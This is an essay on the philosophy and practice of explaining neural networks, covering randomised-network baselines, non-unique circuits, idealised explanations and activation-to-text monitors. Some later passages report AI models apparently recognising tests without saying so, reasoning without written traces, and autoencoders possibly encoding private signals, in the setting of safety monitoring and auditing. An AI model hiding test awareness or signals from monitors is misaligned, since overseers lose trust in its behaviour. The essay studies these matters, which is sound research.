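Ylikoski suspects that scientists suffer from the illusion too. Journals have detailed rules for reporting data and methods but none for presenting explanations. Unlike Keil's participants, a researcher at the edge of a field has no expert's answer to check against. Researchers have since reported the illusion in expert adults. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that it will grow as AI systems make answers easier to get, because people may mistake what they can look up for what they know.

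One easy remedy, based on this procedure, is to have people write out an explanation before they rate it. For a network, having them commit to a prediction would be even better, because the prediction can also be wrong.

### Plausible findings in networks that have learned nothing

The simplest way to find out whether a method can produce false explanations is to use it on a network that has learned nothing. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps this way, replacing the weights of trained networks with random numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that the maps can still look plausible. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so if the map still outlines the bird, the outline must come from the photograph and the method, and it would look equally convincing whatever the network had learned.

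Later work also found the opposite fault. Some researchers showed that tiny changes to an image can alter its map substantially. Others built images that let them change the map almost at will while the network's output stayed the same. The impossibility theorems concern scores that are correct but don't answer the user's question, whereas these experiments raise the more basic doubt of whether a map depends on the network's behaviour at all.

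*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. A scan contains thousands of spots, and a few will match any pattern by chance unless the analysis corrects for the number of comparisons.

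The same thing happens with networks. The researchers gave BERT, an early language model, random weights and had it process 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe, a simple model trained to read information from activations, could also tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the weak correlations, but other cases are harder to handle. The paper cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in untrained language models, and in which searches for circuits succeeded in random networks. An easily named feature is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the concept.

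The proposed remedy is a statistical test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and compute a score each time, such as the accuracy of a probe. If K of the random copies score at least as high as the trained network, then

p = (1 + K)/(B + 1)

A small p means that a random network would rarely do as well as the trained one. If none of 100 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 of them match it, p is 31/101, or about 0.31, and there is little reason to think that the finding depends on training.

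Probes for positive and negative reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed this comparison only in the middle layers. A third test used Pythia-160m, a small language model whose activations appear to encode where places are on the map. The numbers that represent each word before the first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through layers with random weights lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network.

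The other layers of BERT may still contain information about nouns and verbs, since much of that information is present in the words themselves and remains after they pass through random layers. The test measures what training added, which is what claims about a network's "knowledge" are usually meant to describe. The paper also calls the test a low bar. An explanation that passes it depends on something the network learned, but may still describe that thing wrongly.

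### Eighty-five perfect circuits

A trained network can also have too many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for them to list every possible circuit. One had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one input is on.

Méloux and colleagues tried two ways to find an explanation of such a network. One is to find a circuit and then work out what each neuron in it does. The other is to start with an algorithm and search the network for neurons that carry it out.

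They first tested each possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

For the other approach, the researchers tested two algorithms. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Another is to check separately for the first input without the second and for the second without the first. Someone who thinks the network uses the first method expects part of it to detect when both inputs are on, which the second method doesn't require. To test an algorithm, the researchers copied activations from a run on one input into a run on another and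 checked whether the output changed as the algorithm implied. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 places in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow these to a single explanation. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, up to about four, which gives some hope that networks with more to do have fewer competing explanations.

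These are toy networks, but Chen, Jin and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026). They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all the others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of roughly 32,500, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. The sets shared only 96 connections, which is 4.1% of the two sets combined and close to what chance would give.

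Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally has several mechanisms for the task, each sufficient by itself, unlike the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found, which take over only after damage. One of their results makes this less certain. When they removed the first set from the full model, over nine tenths of the second set was still in place, yet the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The second set can evidently do the task alone, but not when the rest of the remaining model is present. It may be a mechanism that the search assembled from the model's parts rather than one the model uses.

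Other results suggest that the problem is real but more common in some cases than in others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in three families of language models and found that alternative groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and got different circuits that were not functionally interchangeable, so it matters which one a reader learns.

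### Could a just-so story pass?

Reviewing de Regt's book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Khalifa objects that a just-so story could satisfy CUP. Such a story, like Kipling's tale of how the leopard got his spots, is written to fit an outcome the author already knows. It is intelligible, fits the known facts and doesn't contradict itself, but it is hard to see why it would provide understanding. Khalifa thinks de Regt makes the problem worse by letting scientists weigh empirical adequacy and consistency differently from case to case.

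Explanations of networks are very vulnerable to this objection. Without its features for the 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 to 36 + 59. The explanation that it had added the 9 to itself was easy to follow and fitted the result.

A second intervention, suppressing the 9 instead, showed that this explanation was wrong, so interventions may supply what CUP lacks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example that shows when they do. Applied to the lender's network, the example has two parts, A and B, that each become active if an applicant has ever been bankrupt, and the network refuses anyone for whom either part is active. The table lists three candidate explanations, and its last two columns concern an applicant who has never been bankrupt but for whom a researcher switches one part on by hand.

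| Explanation | Bankrupt applicant | Never bankrupt | A switched on | B switched on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A does the work | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| B does the work | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| Either is enough | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |

The network does what the bottom row predicts, but all three explanations pass the usual test of a circuit, which is to delete everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. Preferring smaller circuits makes things worse, because it favours the two wrong explanations and doesn't distinguish between them. Switching the parts on separately rules out both wrong explanations.

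This suggests that, for networks, CUP should require empirical adequacy to cover the results of interventions, including some that the researchers did not use when they built the explanation. No context should lower this minimum. Few just-so stories would meet this standard. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti likewise list accuracy and intelligibility as separate necessary conditions, though for ideal rather than ordinary understanding.

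Interventions still don't fully settle whether an explanation is correct. The XOR network passed the interchange test for two different algorithms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites work in which the same kind of test succeeded on random networks, which can happen when researchers allow very flexible ways of matching an algorithm to activations. Results also depend on the kind of intervention. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with those from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

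Some of this disagreement is predictable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes putting activations from an altered prompt into a normal run from putting normal activations into an altered run. The first procedure finds every part of a chain when the task needs them all, because corrupting any one of them harms performance. It misses parts that can each do the job alone, because the others still work when one is corrupted. Only the second procedure finds those, because restoring any one of them is enough. A researcher who uses one procedure may therefore miss most of a circuit without seeing anything wrong.

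How much it matters that several explanations survive depends on the goal. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which gives the same predictions whether physicists use Lagrange's formulation or Hamilton's. A pragmatist could likewise accept two accounts of a network. An engineer who only wants to change the output needs just one account that works. But if she wants to be sure that the network can no longer do something dangerous, she needs to know every part that could do it, and an account of one sufficient circuit will give her false confidence.

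### When falsehood does no harm

Critics such as Boris Babic and colleagues say that methods like LIME provide only "ersatz understanding". LIME's weighted sum computes something quite different from what the network computes, and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher replies in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that the same is true of many good scientific models.

In one of his examples, a vampire bat that has failed to feed may get regurgitated blood from another bat. Biologists explain how this could evolve by modeling it as a repeated game between two players, in which a player benefits in the long run by helping those who help. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false of bats, but they remove the effects of chance and of mixing genes, which would otherwise obscure the pattern.

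Fleisher names three signs that a falsehood is a useful idealisation rather than a mistake: it makes the model simpler, marks some factor as unimportant by giving it an obviously false value, and brings out a causal pattern that people care about. He finds all three in LIME, which uses a simple weighted sum. LIME greys out the parts of a photograph that made no important difference, and it concentrates on small changes, which are the ones a loan applicant can usually make. In one case it revealed that a network was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

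The part about obviously false values is the weakest, because a zero in an explanation of a network needn't look false. A network could ignore an applicant's income, so if an explanation gives income a zero, Tomas can't tell whether the network ignores income or the method rounded its effect to zero.

Fleisher also considers the worry about just-so stories. He answers that scientists can study the evolution of bats or subatomic particles only through models, which they trust because the models fit the evidence and make good predictions, and that explanations of AI should meet the same standard. He concedes that many may not meet it yet, since LIME and SHAP often disagree about which inputs mattered, and claims only that there is no objection in principle. That claim seems right, but there is less excuse for leaving an explanation of a network untested, since anyone with access to the network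 can rerun it in a few seconds, which is impossible with the evolution of bats.

Oh defends such explanations with an idea called bounded factivity, which allows an explanation to be false in places if its users know where it is false and stay within those limits. His main example is a study of pancreas tissue in which attribution methods drew attention to fat cells near the insulin-producing islets. The researchers then measured the distances and found that the islets of people with type 2 diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells.

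This defence works less well when people want to understand the network itself, because there is no tissue to measure. Oh leaves generative models out of the argument and admits that he has not made the limits measurable. For a network, one could at least start by reporting how far an input can change before the explanation no longer matches the network's behaviour.

Whether an idealisation is harmful depends mostly on the question it is used to answer. Suppose the lender explains its network with the additive rule 10r + 4m, although the network multiplies. The false rule gives Tomas the right answer if he asks whether repaying some debt would lower his score, but the wrong one if he asks whether halving his debts would get him the loan, and that discourages him from trying. The rule is worse for the engineer, because for someone with no debts and three missed payments it gives a score of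 12 and so a sensible refusal, which hides the fault she is looking for.

So an idealisation becomes harmful when its false part changes an answer that someone will act on, and that person hasn't been warned. If Tomas knew that the rule was reliable only about the direction of a change, he could ask the lender to run the case he has in mind. The feeling of understanding makes this harm more likely, because someone satisfied with an explanation is unlikely to ask.

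### Choosing between rivals

When several explanations fit, scientists usually appeal to further qualities such as simplicity. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list such qualities and call them explanatory virtues, meaning qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. De Regt's intelligibility consists instead of qualities that make a theory easier to use. An explanation can therefore be easy to use but have few explanatory virtues, or the reverse.

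Among explanations that already meet their definition of mechanistic interpretability, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

An explanation's fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data nobody had when it was devised, while its accuracy is the probability it gives to the data people did have. A just-so story is highly accurate but not especially fruitful. Fruitfulness is the virtue that best complements the recognition test, because the test establishes that people can see what an explanation implies about a new case, and fruitfulness measures whether those implications come true.

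An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is its accuracy and k(E) its complexity. Suppose one measures both terms in bits, and someone rescues a failed explanation by adding an exception that takes 20 bits to state. The exception is worthwhile only if it makes the observed data at least 2²⁰, or about a million, times more probable. An exception that covers a single awkward result will seldom manage that. The story about Claude adding the surviving digit to itself could be saved by saying that it does so only with nines, but the patch would cost more than it gained.

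One can measure an explanation's simplicity by the number of things it mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that would generate it, and these measures may rank competing explanations differently. Work on sparse autoencoders normally counts active features. Ayonrinde and colleagues found that minimising the total length of the description instead avoided some unwanted splitting of features and made the resulting explanation unique.

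Existing methods differ in how well they satisfy the virtues on the list. Some features that a sparse autoencoder finds have almost no effect on the model's output, so a researcher could change them freely without contradicting any evidence about the model's behavior. Circuit researchers usually study one task at a time and don't count it in an explanation's favor if it reuses parts across related tasks. Compact proofs have many of the virtues, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider them promising.

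The virtues don't always favor one explanation. In the example with the two bankruptcy detectors, the explanations that attribute the behavior to A alone and to B alone are equally simple and equally hard to vary, and only a new experiment shows that both are wrong. When no available experiment can distinguish between the remaining explanations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. An engineer who reads that either A or B may be enough by itself will know not to assume that deleting A stops the network from checking for bankruptcy.

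## Whether a large network has an explanation of human size

Practice and better diagrams can make an explanation easier to use but not shorter. A can of air contains far more molecules than any network has weights, yet a few sentences of kinetic theory explain its pressure, because the molecules are alike and the pressure depends only on their average motion. A trained network's weights differ, and its answers depend on those differences. People can predict what a large network will do only if a useful part of its behaviour follows from an explanation they can hold in mind.

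### How much the explanation has to cover

Some behaviour can't be derived from a short explanation. Suppose a language model has memorised a million unrelated facts, each of which picks one answer out of about a thousand. Specifying each answer takes about 10 bits, so an explanation that implied all the answers would need at least ten million bits. That is 1.25 megabytes, roughly a 200,000-word book in plain text. A cleverer explanation couldn't be shorter, because unrelated facts have no pattern to exploit.

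Few people need that account. Someone can understand how a model looks up capital cities without knowing every capital it has stored, just as a physicist understands the air in the can without knowing where each molecule is.

The length of an explanation also depends on how exact it has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. The lender's network computes approximately 10r(1 + m). That formula is an explanation of human size, and it is enough for a person who wants to know which of two applicants will score higher, unless their scores are nearly equal. A person who needs every score to three decimal places may need all the weights, so for that purpose the network perhaps has no explanation of human size.

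### Parts that won't come apart

A mechanistic explanation divides a network into parts, which works well only if each part does roughly the same job whatever the other parts are doing. Joachim Stein's 2026 talk *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?* starts from the view of several philosophers that some systems have too complex a structure to divide in this way. Neural networks seem to be such systems. So either they are less complex than they look, or mechanistic interpretability doesn't really provide mechanistic explanations. Stein argues that the evidence counts against the first option and that case studies of central examples support the second.

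GPT-2 small gives this argument some support, because its backup heads behave differently depending on whether the usual name movers are working. If many parts behaved like this, an explanation would soon become unmanageable. Twenty parts that can each be on or off have more than a million combinations, and the explanation might have to describe what each part does in every one.

The networks that do modular addition are a counterexample, at least for small networks. Researchers separated them into frequencies and correctly predicted which frequencies the networks could do without. Kästner and Crook reply that decomposability comes in degrees, which also seems better than treating it as all or nothing.

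Even if Stein is right that the central examples aren't mechanistic explanations, they may still provide understanding, because De Regt's revised criterion requires an intelligible representation, which needn't describe a mechanism. The resistance to decomposition is the more serious half of Stein's argument because it affects how long an explanation is, as well as what philosophers should call it.

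### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a different obstacle in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that language models sometimes learn a compact circuit that replaces many memorised facts with one principle, which they count as a kind of understanding in the model. But cruder methods remain alongside the circuit, such as repeating fragments of training text, relying on which words often follow which, and using rules of thumb based on shallow correlations. Beckmann and Queloz regard this parallel use of different mechanisms as one way models diverge from human thinking.

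A correct explanation of the compact circuit can therefore lead to wrong predictions. Suppose the circuit adds 3 to the score of the right answer, while a familiar phrase in the prompt adds 4 to the score of a wrong one. A reader who knows only about the circuit will wrongly expect the network to give the right answer. To do better, she needs to know about that phrase and any others with a similar effect. The list of such phrases could be very long, even if the circuit may take only a paragraph to describe.

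Researchers can sometimes explain a computation that uses parallel mechanisms, as they did with Claude 3.5 Haiku's three paths for adding 36 and 59. There were few paths, each had an identifiable job, and the researchers could say how they combined. Explanation gets harder when there are more mechanisms and when the balance between them changes more often from one prompt to the next.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott drew a more general conclusion in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compared networks with other complex systems, such as brains and the weather, whose behaviour comes from a great many interacting parts. They doubted that anyone could compress such a system into an explanation people can grasp, and recommended starting from patterns across the whole network instead of its smallest parts. This is a good objection to building explanations up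 from individual weights, but a weaker one to short explanations in general, because meteorologists can reason about fronts and pressure systems without tracking each air molecule.

It is uncertain whether low-level findings lead to such higher-level concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who are hopeful about the field, concede that low-level explanations may be difficult or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones. They also point out that people usually deal with systems built around models, and that several models working together, like the participants in a marketplace, may have properties that no analysis of one model would reveal.

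### Explanatory Optimism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope that none of these obstacles is fundamental, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this hope as a conjecture. Let C_M be the set of concepts a machine uses and C_H the set a person understands, so that C_M \ C_H is the set of machine concepts the person lacks. The person could learn some of these with effort and a good explanation. Others might be impossible to translate into human terms, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call those alien concepts. If a model relied heavily on alien concepts, researchers could never explain most of what it did.

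They call the conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It applies to any intelligence whose implicit explanatory knowledge lies "within some explanatory complexity class", and it has two versions:

- **Strong:** everything important for that intelligence's behaviour is human-understandable.
- **Weak:** most of its important behaviour is human-understandable.

They offer no arguments for either version. They also leave others to define an explanatory complexity class and to say how much counts as "most", though they mention the share of variation explained as one possible measure. The idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch, and it resembles the result that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps an intelligence can likewise explain anything that another intelligence of the same class can.

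A single alien concept would refute the strong version if it mattered to the behaviour of a model in the class. Refuting the weak version would require evidence that a large share of the important behaviour depends on such concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a convincing case against the weak version should lead researchers in the field to consider reorienting their work.

Neither refutation would be easy to produce. Failing to understand a model in 2026 wouldn't refute the strong version, which allows people enough time, good explanations, memory devices and other tools. Because the complexity class is undefined, a defender could also say that any model people fail to understand falls outside it. As it stands, the principle is more useful as a description of what the field assumes than as a testable hypothesis.

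The principle could also be true without giving anyone an explanation of human size. Like a computer, a person with enough paper could imitate any network by doing its arithmetic, but would understand nothing by doing so. Similarly, if understanding allows unlimited time and tools, a proof that takes a lifetime to read could count as understandable. The recognition test is stricter, because it requires people to see consequences without calculating them.

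A better reason for hope is that training sometimes favours short solutions. Beckmann and Queloz describe "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to answer new ones correctly. As this happens, measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall, as though one rule had replaced a long list of cases. The modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed went through such a change. But much of what a large model learns from ordinary text probably doesn't follow an exact rule like the one for modular addition.

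### Whether design matters more than size

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, found that the design of attention was a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit was. The study tested many researchers' expectation that larger models are harder to explain, using six language models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

An attention head uses queries to express what it is looking for, keys to decide which earlier words match, and values to determine what it copies from them. In the Pythia models, each head has its own keys and values. In the Qwen2.5 models, groups of heads share them, which saves memory. If a layer has h heads and k sets of keys and values, each set serves

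r = h/k

heads. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads and 4 sets in each layer, so every set serves 7 heads.

Venkatesh ablated the most important heads one after another and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage. The tasks were naming the recipient in sentences like the one about Mary and John, continuing a repeated sequence, and recalling facts that every model in the same family knew.

| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
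| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the recipient | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Repeated sequences | 22 | 6 | 28 | 6 |
| Recalling facts | 50 | 1 | 93 | 1 |

The two larger models differ from each other far more than either differs from its smaller relative. In Qwen2.5, the important heads were also the same for easier and harder facts, while in the two larger Pythia models they changed substantially. When the important heads stay the same, someone who learns to read a circuit on one set of prompts is more likely to be able to read it on the next.

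The counts exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Removing one shared set of values from Qwen2.5-7B interferes with seven heads at once, so a single ablation there does more than one in Pythia. The two families also had different training data and training methods, and Venkatesh accepts that only matched models with and without sharing could isolate the effect of attention.

A bigger question is what the critical head does. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, it is in the first layer for both recipients and facts. Removing it may therefore damage something that every later layer needs, which would stop the behaviour without showing how the model produces it. Concentrated damage shows where to look, but it isn't yet a short explanation of the behaviour. The experiment does weaken the assumption that size alone determines whether a network has a short explanation. Venkatesh notes that most of the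 leading models in use already share keys and values in this way or a similar one.

Work on image recognition gives similar evidence. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire retrained InceptionV1, the classifier with the curve circuit, using improvements other engineers had designed to help deep layers learn. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he reports that almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, while 99 to 100% were in the retrained model, which had the same training data and number of neurons. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while larger versions had neurons for many particular kinds of car.

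### Simple neurons in very large numbers

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. Neurons in many recent models can output both positive and negative numbers, and he treats the two signs, or "poles", separately. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Poles that seem to mix several meanings often turn out to have one meaning that has spread. For instance, one neuron's response began with "iy", then spread to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

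Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how much such descriptions let someone predict. AI agents experimented on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and described them. Given only a description, another model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. That comparison is fairly easy, since random text is unlikely to mention what the neuron responds to. A harder test was to remove a neuron and replace its activity, word by word, with the activity its description implied. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

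Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and thought it too readily counted neurons as having a single meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI...* (2026). The number of neurons is an even bigger problem for the recognition test. Tigges and colleagues found that the model they studied did almost as well when they kept only the most active 7.8% of its neurons for each word, which is 320 neurons in each layer. A model with 40 such layers would use 12,800 neurons for a single word, and a ten-word description of each would come to 128,000 words.

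The number of neurons needed rises as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each word to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%, the rise that Tigges and colleagues had found. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many. A larger model may well need a longer explanation even if its parts are easier to name.

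Cammarata argues that explanations constrain one another, as the entries in a crossword do, so understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), reviews the reactions to the essay and concludes that it is an important advance but doesn't show that interpretability will soon be solved. The crossword argument is plausible as a claim about finding and checking explanations. It doesn't show that anyone could use the finished explanation without searching it, since an explanation with a million parts would be too big to remember even if each part were easy to understand.

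Nobody has to read all the descriptions, however, if a few neurons are enough for the purpose. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to a model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in altered models. These results are useful, but detecting harmful text is different from predicting when a model will write it.

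### What the laboratories decided

Two of the leading companies have moved away from complete explanations. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give less priority to sparse autoencoders, after simpler probes outperformed them at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. In December *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's wider shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team now chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage and judges progress by empirical results. Nanda, who leads the team, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and said he was influenced partly by Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested.

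Disappointment with learned features went beyond one company. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), different teams that mapped the features of the same model got different results, and features that had looked precise turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God", for example, might respond to anything awe-inspiring, or to text with no apparent connection to God.

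Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. The change is partly due to urgency. People have been able to monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, but newer models do more of their work without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that turn activations into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

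These decisions tell us more about the time and effort the work would take than about whether it is possible. A team that needs results within 18 months would be right to drop a project that might take ten years, even if it expected the project to succeed. But both teams had spent years on the ambitious version and had strong reasons to want it to work, so their change of course should lower confidence that short and complete explanations of large models are close. Goodfire's researchers argued the opposite during the same months, and their results are too recent to settle the disagreement.

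### Machines that put activations into words

If people can't read the activations, a machine might do it for them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models to do this, with both models starting as copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of activations, h, into a written description. The second uses only that description to produce a reconstruction, ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ as close to h as possible, so the description has to carry information about h.

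In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. They included facts about users that the conversation implied but nobody had stated, such as a user's occupation. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported these findings. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents did better with the descriptions than without them.

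Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) contrasts its English descriptions of activations with sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, whose output is still complex. A paragraph of English is certainly of human size, but it is less clear whether it is an explanation, because training doesn't explicitly reward the two models for making it faithful or even readable. Suppose the first model writes that the user is a tired nurse asking about doses. If the second model rebuilds the activations from "nurse" and "doses" and ignores "tired", training doesn't penalize the models when "tired" is false. The models could also come to use a phrase as a private signal, which would help the second model for reasons unrelated to the phrase's meaning.

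A description of this kind also shows what is present in the activations, but not necessarily what the answer depends on. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment with edited prompts, such descriptions didn't improve an AI agent's predictions, which suggests that the difference matters. The successes in auditing are real, but they came mostly from a different task, discovering something that the prompt and the answer don't reveal.

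### Using a tool and grasping why it is right

Suppose a monitor reports that a model thinks it is being tested, and the monitor has been right in 95 of the last 100 cases. An overseer then has good reason to believe the report and to discount the model's good behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call this reason extrinsic because it comes from the monitor's record rather than the content of the explanation, as it would if she were consulting an oracle.

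She would have a different kind of reason if she knew that the model was reacting to an implausible company name in the prompt. She could then predict that a realistic name should make the suspicion disappear and that a second implausible name might strengthen it. An experiment would show whether she was wrong. She can't make these predictions from the monitor's record, which may mislead her when the prompts change, much as the British navy's success with lemons against scurvy misled it when it switched to limes.

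A reliable tool can still contribute to understanding, just as students learn most of what they understand from somebody else. The overseer might learn about the company name from the monitor and then work out the rest. On the view that understanding is an ability, whether she understands depends on what she can do with the information, even if a machine supplied it.

### Whether a team with a machine in it understands

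Now suppose she can't work out the rest, but an AI agent can. The agent studies the network, tells her what would happen if the name changed, and is nearly always right. Together they can answer questions she can't answer alone, and one might say that the team understands the network.

De Regt's theory gives this some support, because it makes intelligibility depend on people's tools as well as their skills. De Regt and colleagues already count an engineer as understanding when she reads stresses from a coloured drawing, even though a computer calculated them. Scientists also divide their labour. Perhaps no single person grasps every part of a large experiment, but people would hesitate to say that nobody understands it. If a human colleague took the agent's place, few would object to crediting the group with understanding.

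But the engineer with the coloured drawing judges for herself what a change would do, whereas here the agent makes that judgement and the overseer only reads it. If this counted as the overseer's understanding, anybody with a good enough oracle would pass the recognition test, and the test would no longer draw the distinction it was meant to draw. Krenn and colleagues' physicists wanted to know how their oracle's predictions came about, and telling them that they and the oracle already understood would not answer their question. By the same reasoning, a lender could claim that its network was intelligible to its staff because it had bought an agent that answered questions about the network.

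It would be more accurate to ask separately what the person understands and what the agent understands. The test is awkward to apply to an agent, because everything an agent does is exact calculation. One could require the agent to answer without running the network under study and with much less computation than that network uses. The natural-language autoencoder would have trouble meeting the second condition. Its describing half starts as a copy of the model, and a language model normally needs one pass for every word or piece of a word it writes. A 100-word description therefore takes at least 100 passes through a network about as large as the original. An agent that met both conditions would have a good claim to understand the network, but the overseer would then depend on a second network, which might be no easier for her to explain than the first.

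So the contextual standard can be extended to include machines if they help a person see consequences that she can apply to new cases, but using them to replace her abandons the standard. We can test which is happening by switching the agent off and asking her about a change it hasn't discussed. She doesn't need to be able to answer every such question. An auditor who can foresee the few consequences that matter to her decision can reasonably leave the rest to the agent, as she would to a colleague, as long as somebody checks its track record.

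The same arrangement could make Explanatory Optimism easier to test. Krenn and colleagues proposed that a machine might teach a human student, whom a referee then questions. Agents might reliably predict some behaviour of a network without running it, while many capable students taught by many such agents still couldn't predict it. One such failure would be weak evidence, but if the failures persisted for behaviour that mattered, and better teaching didn't reduce them, they would be the first direct evidence of concepts that people can't learn.
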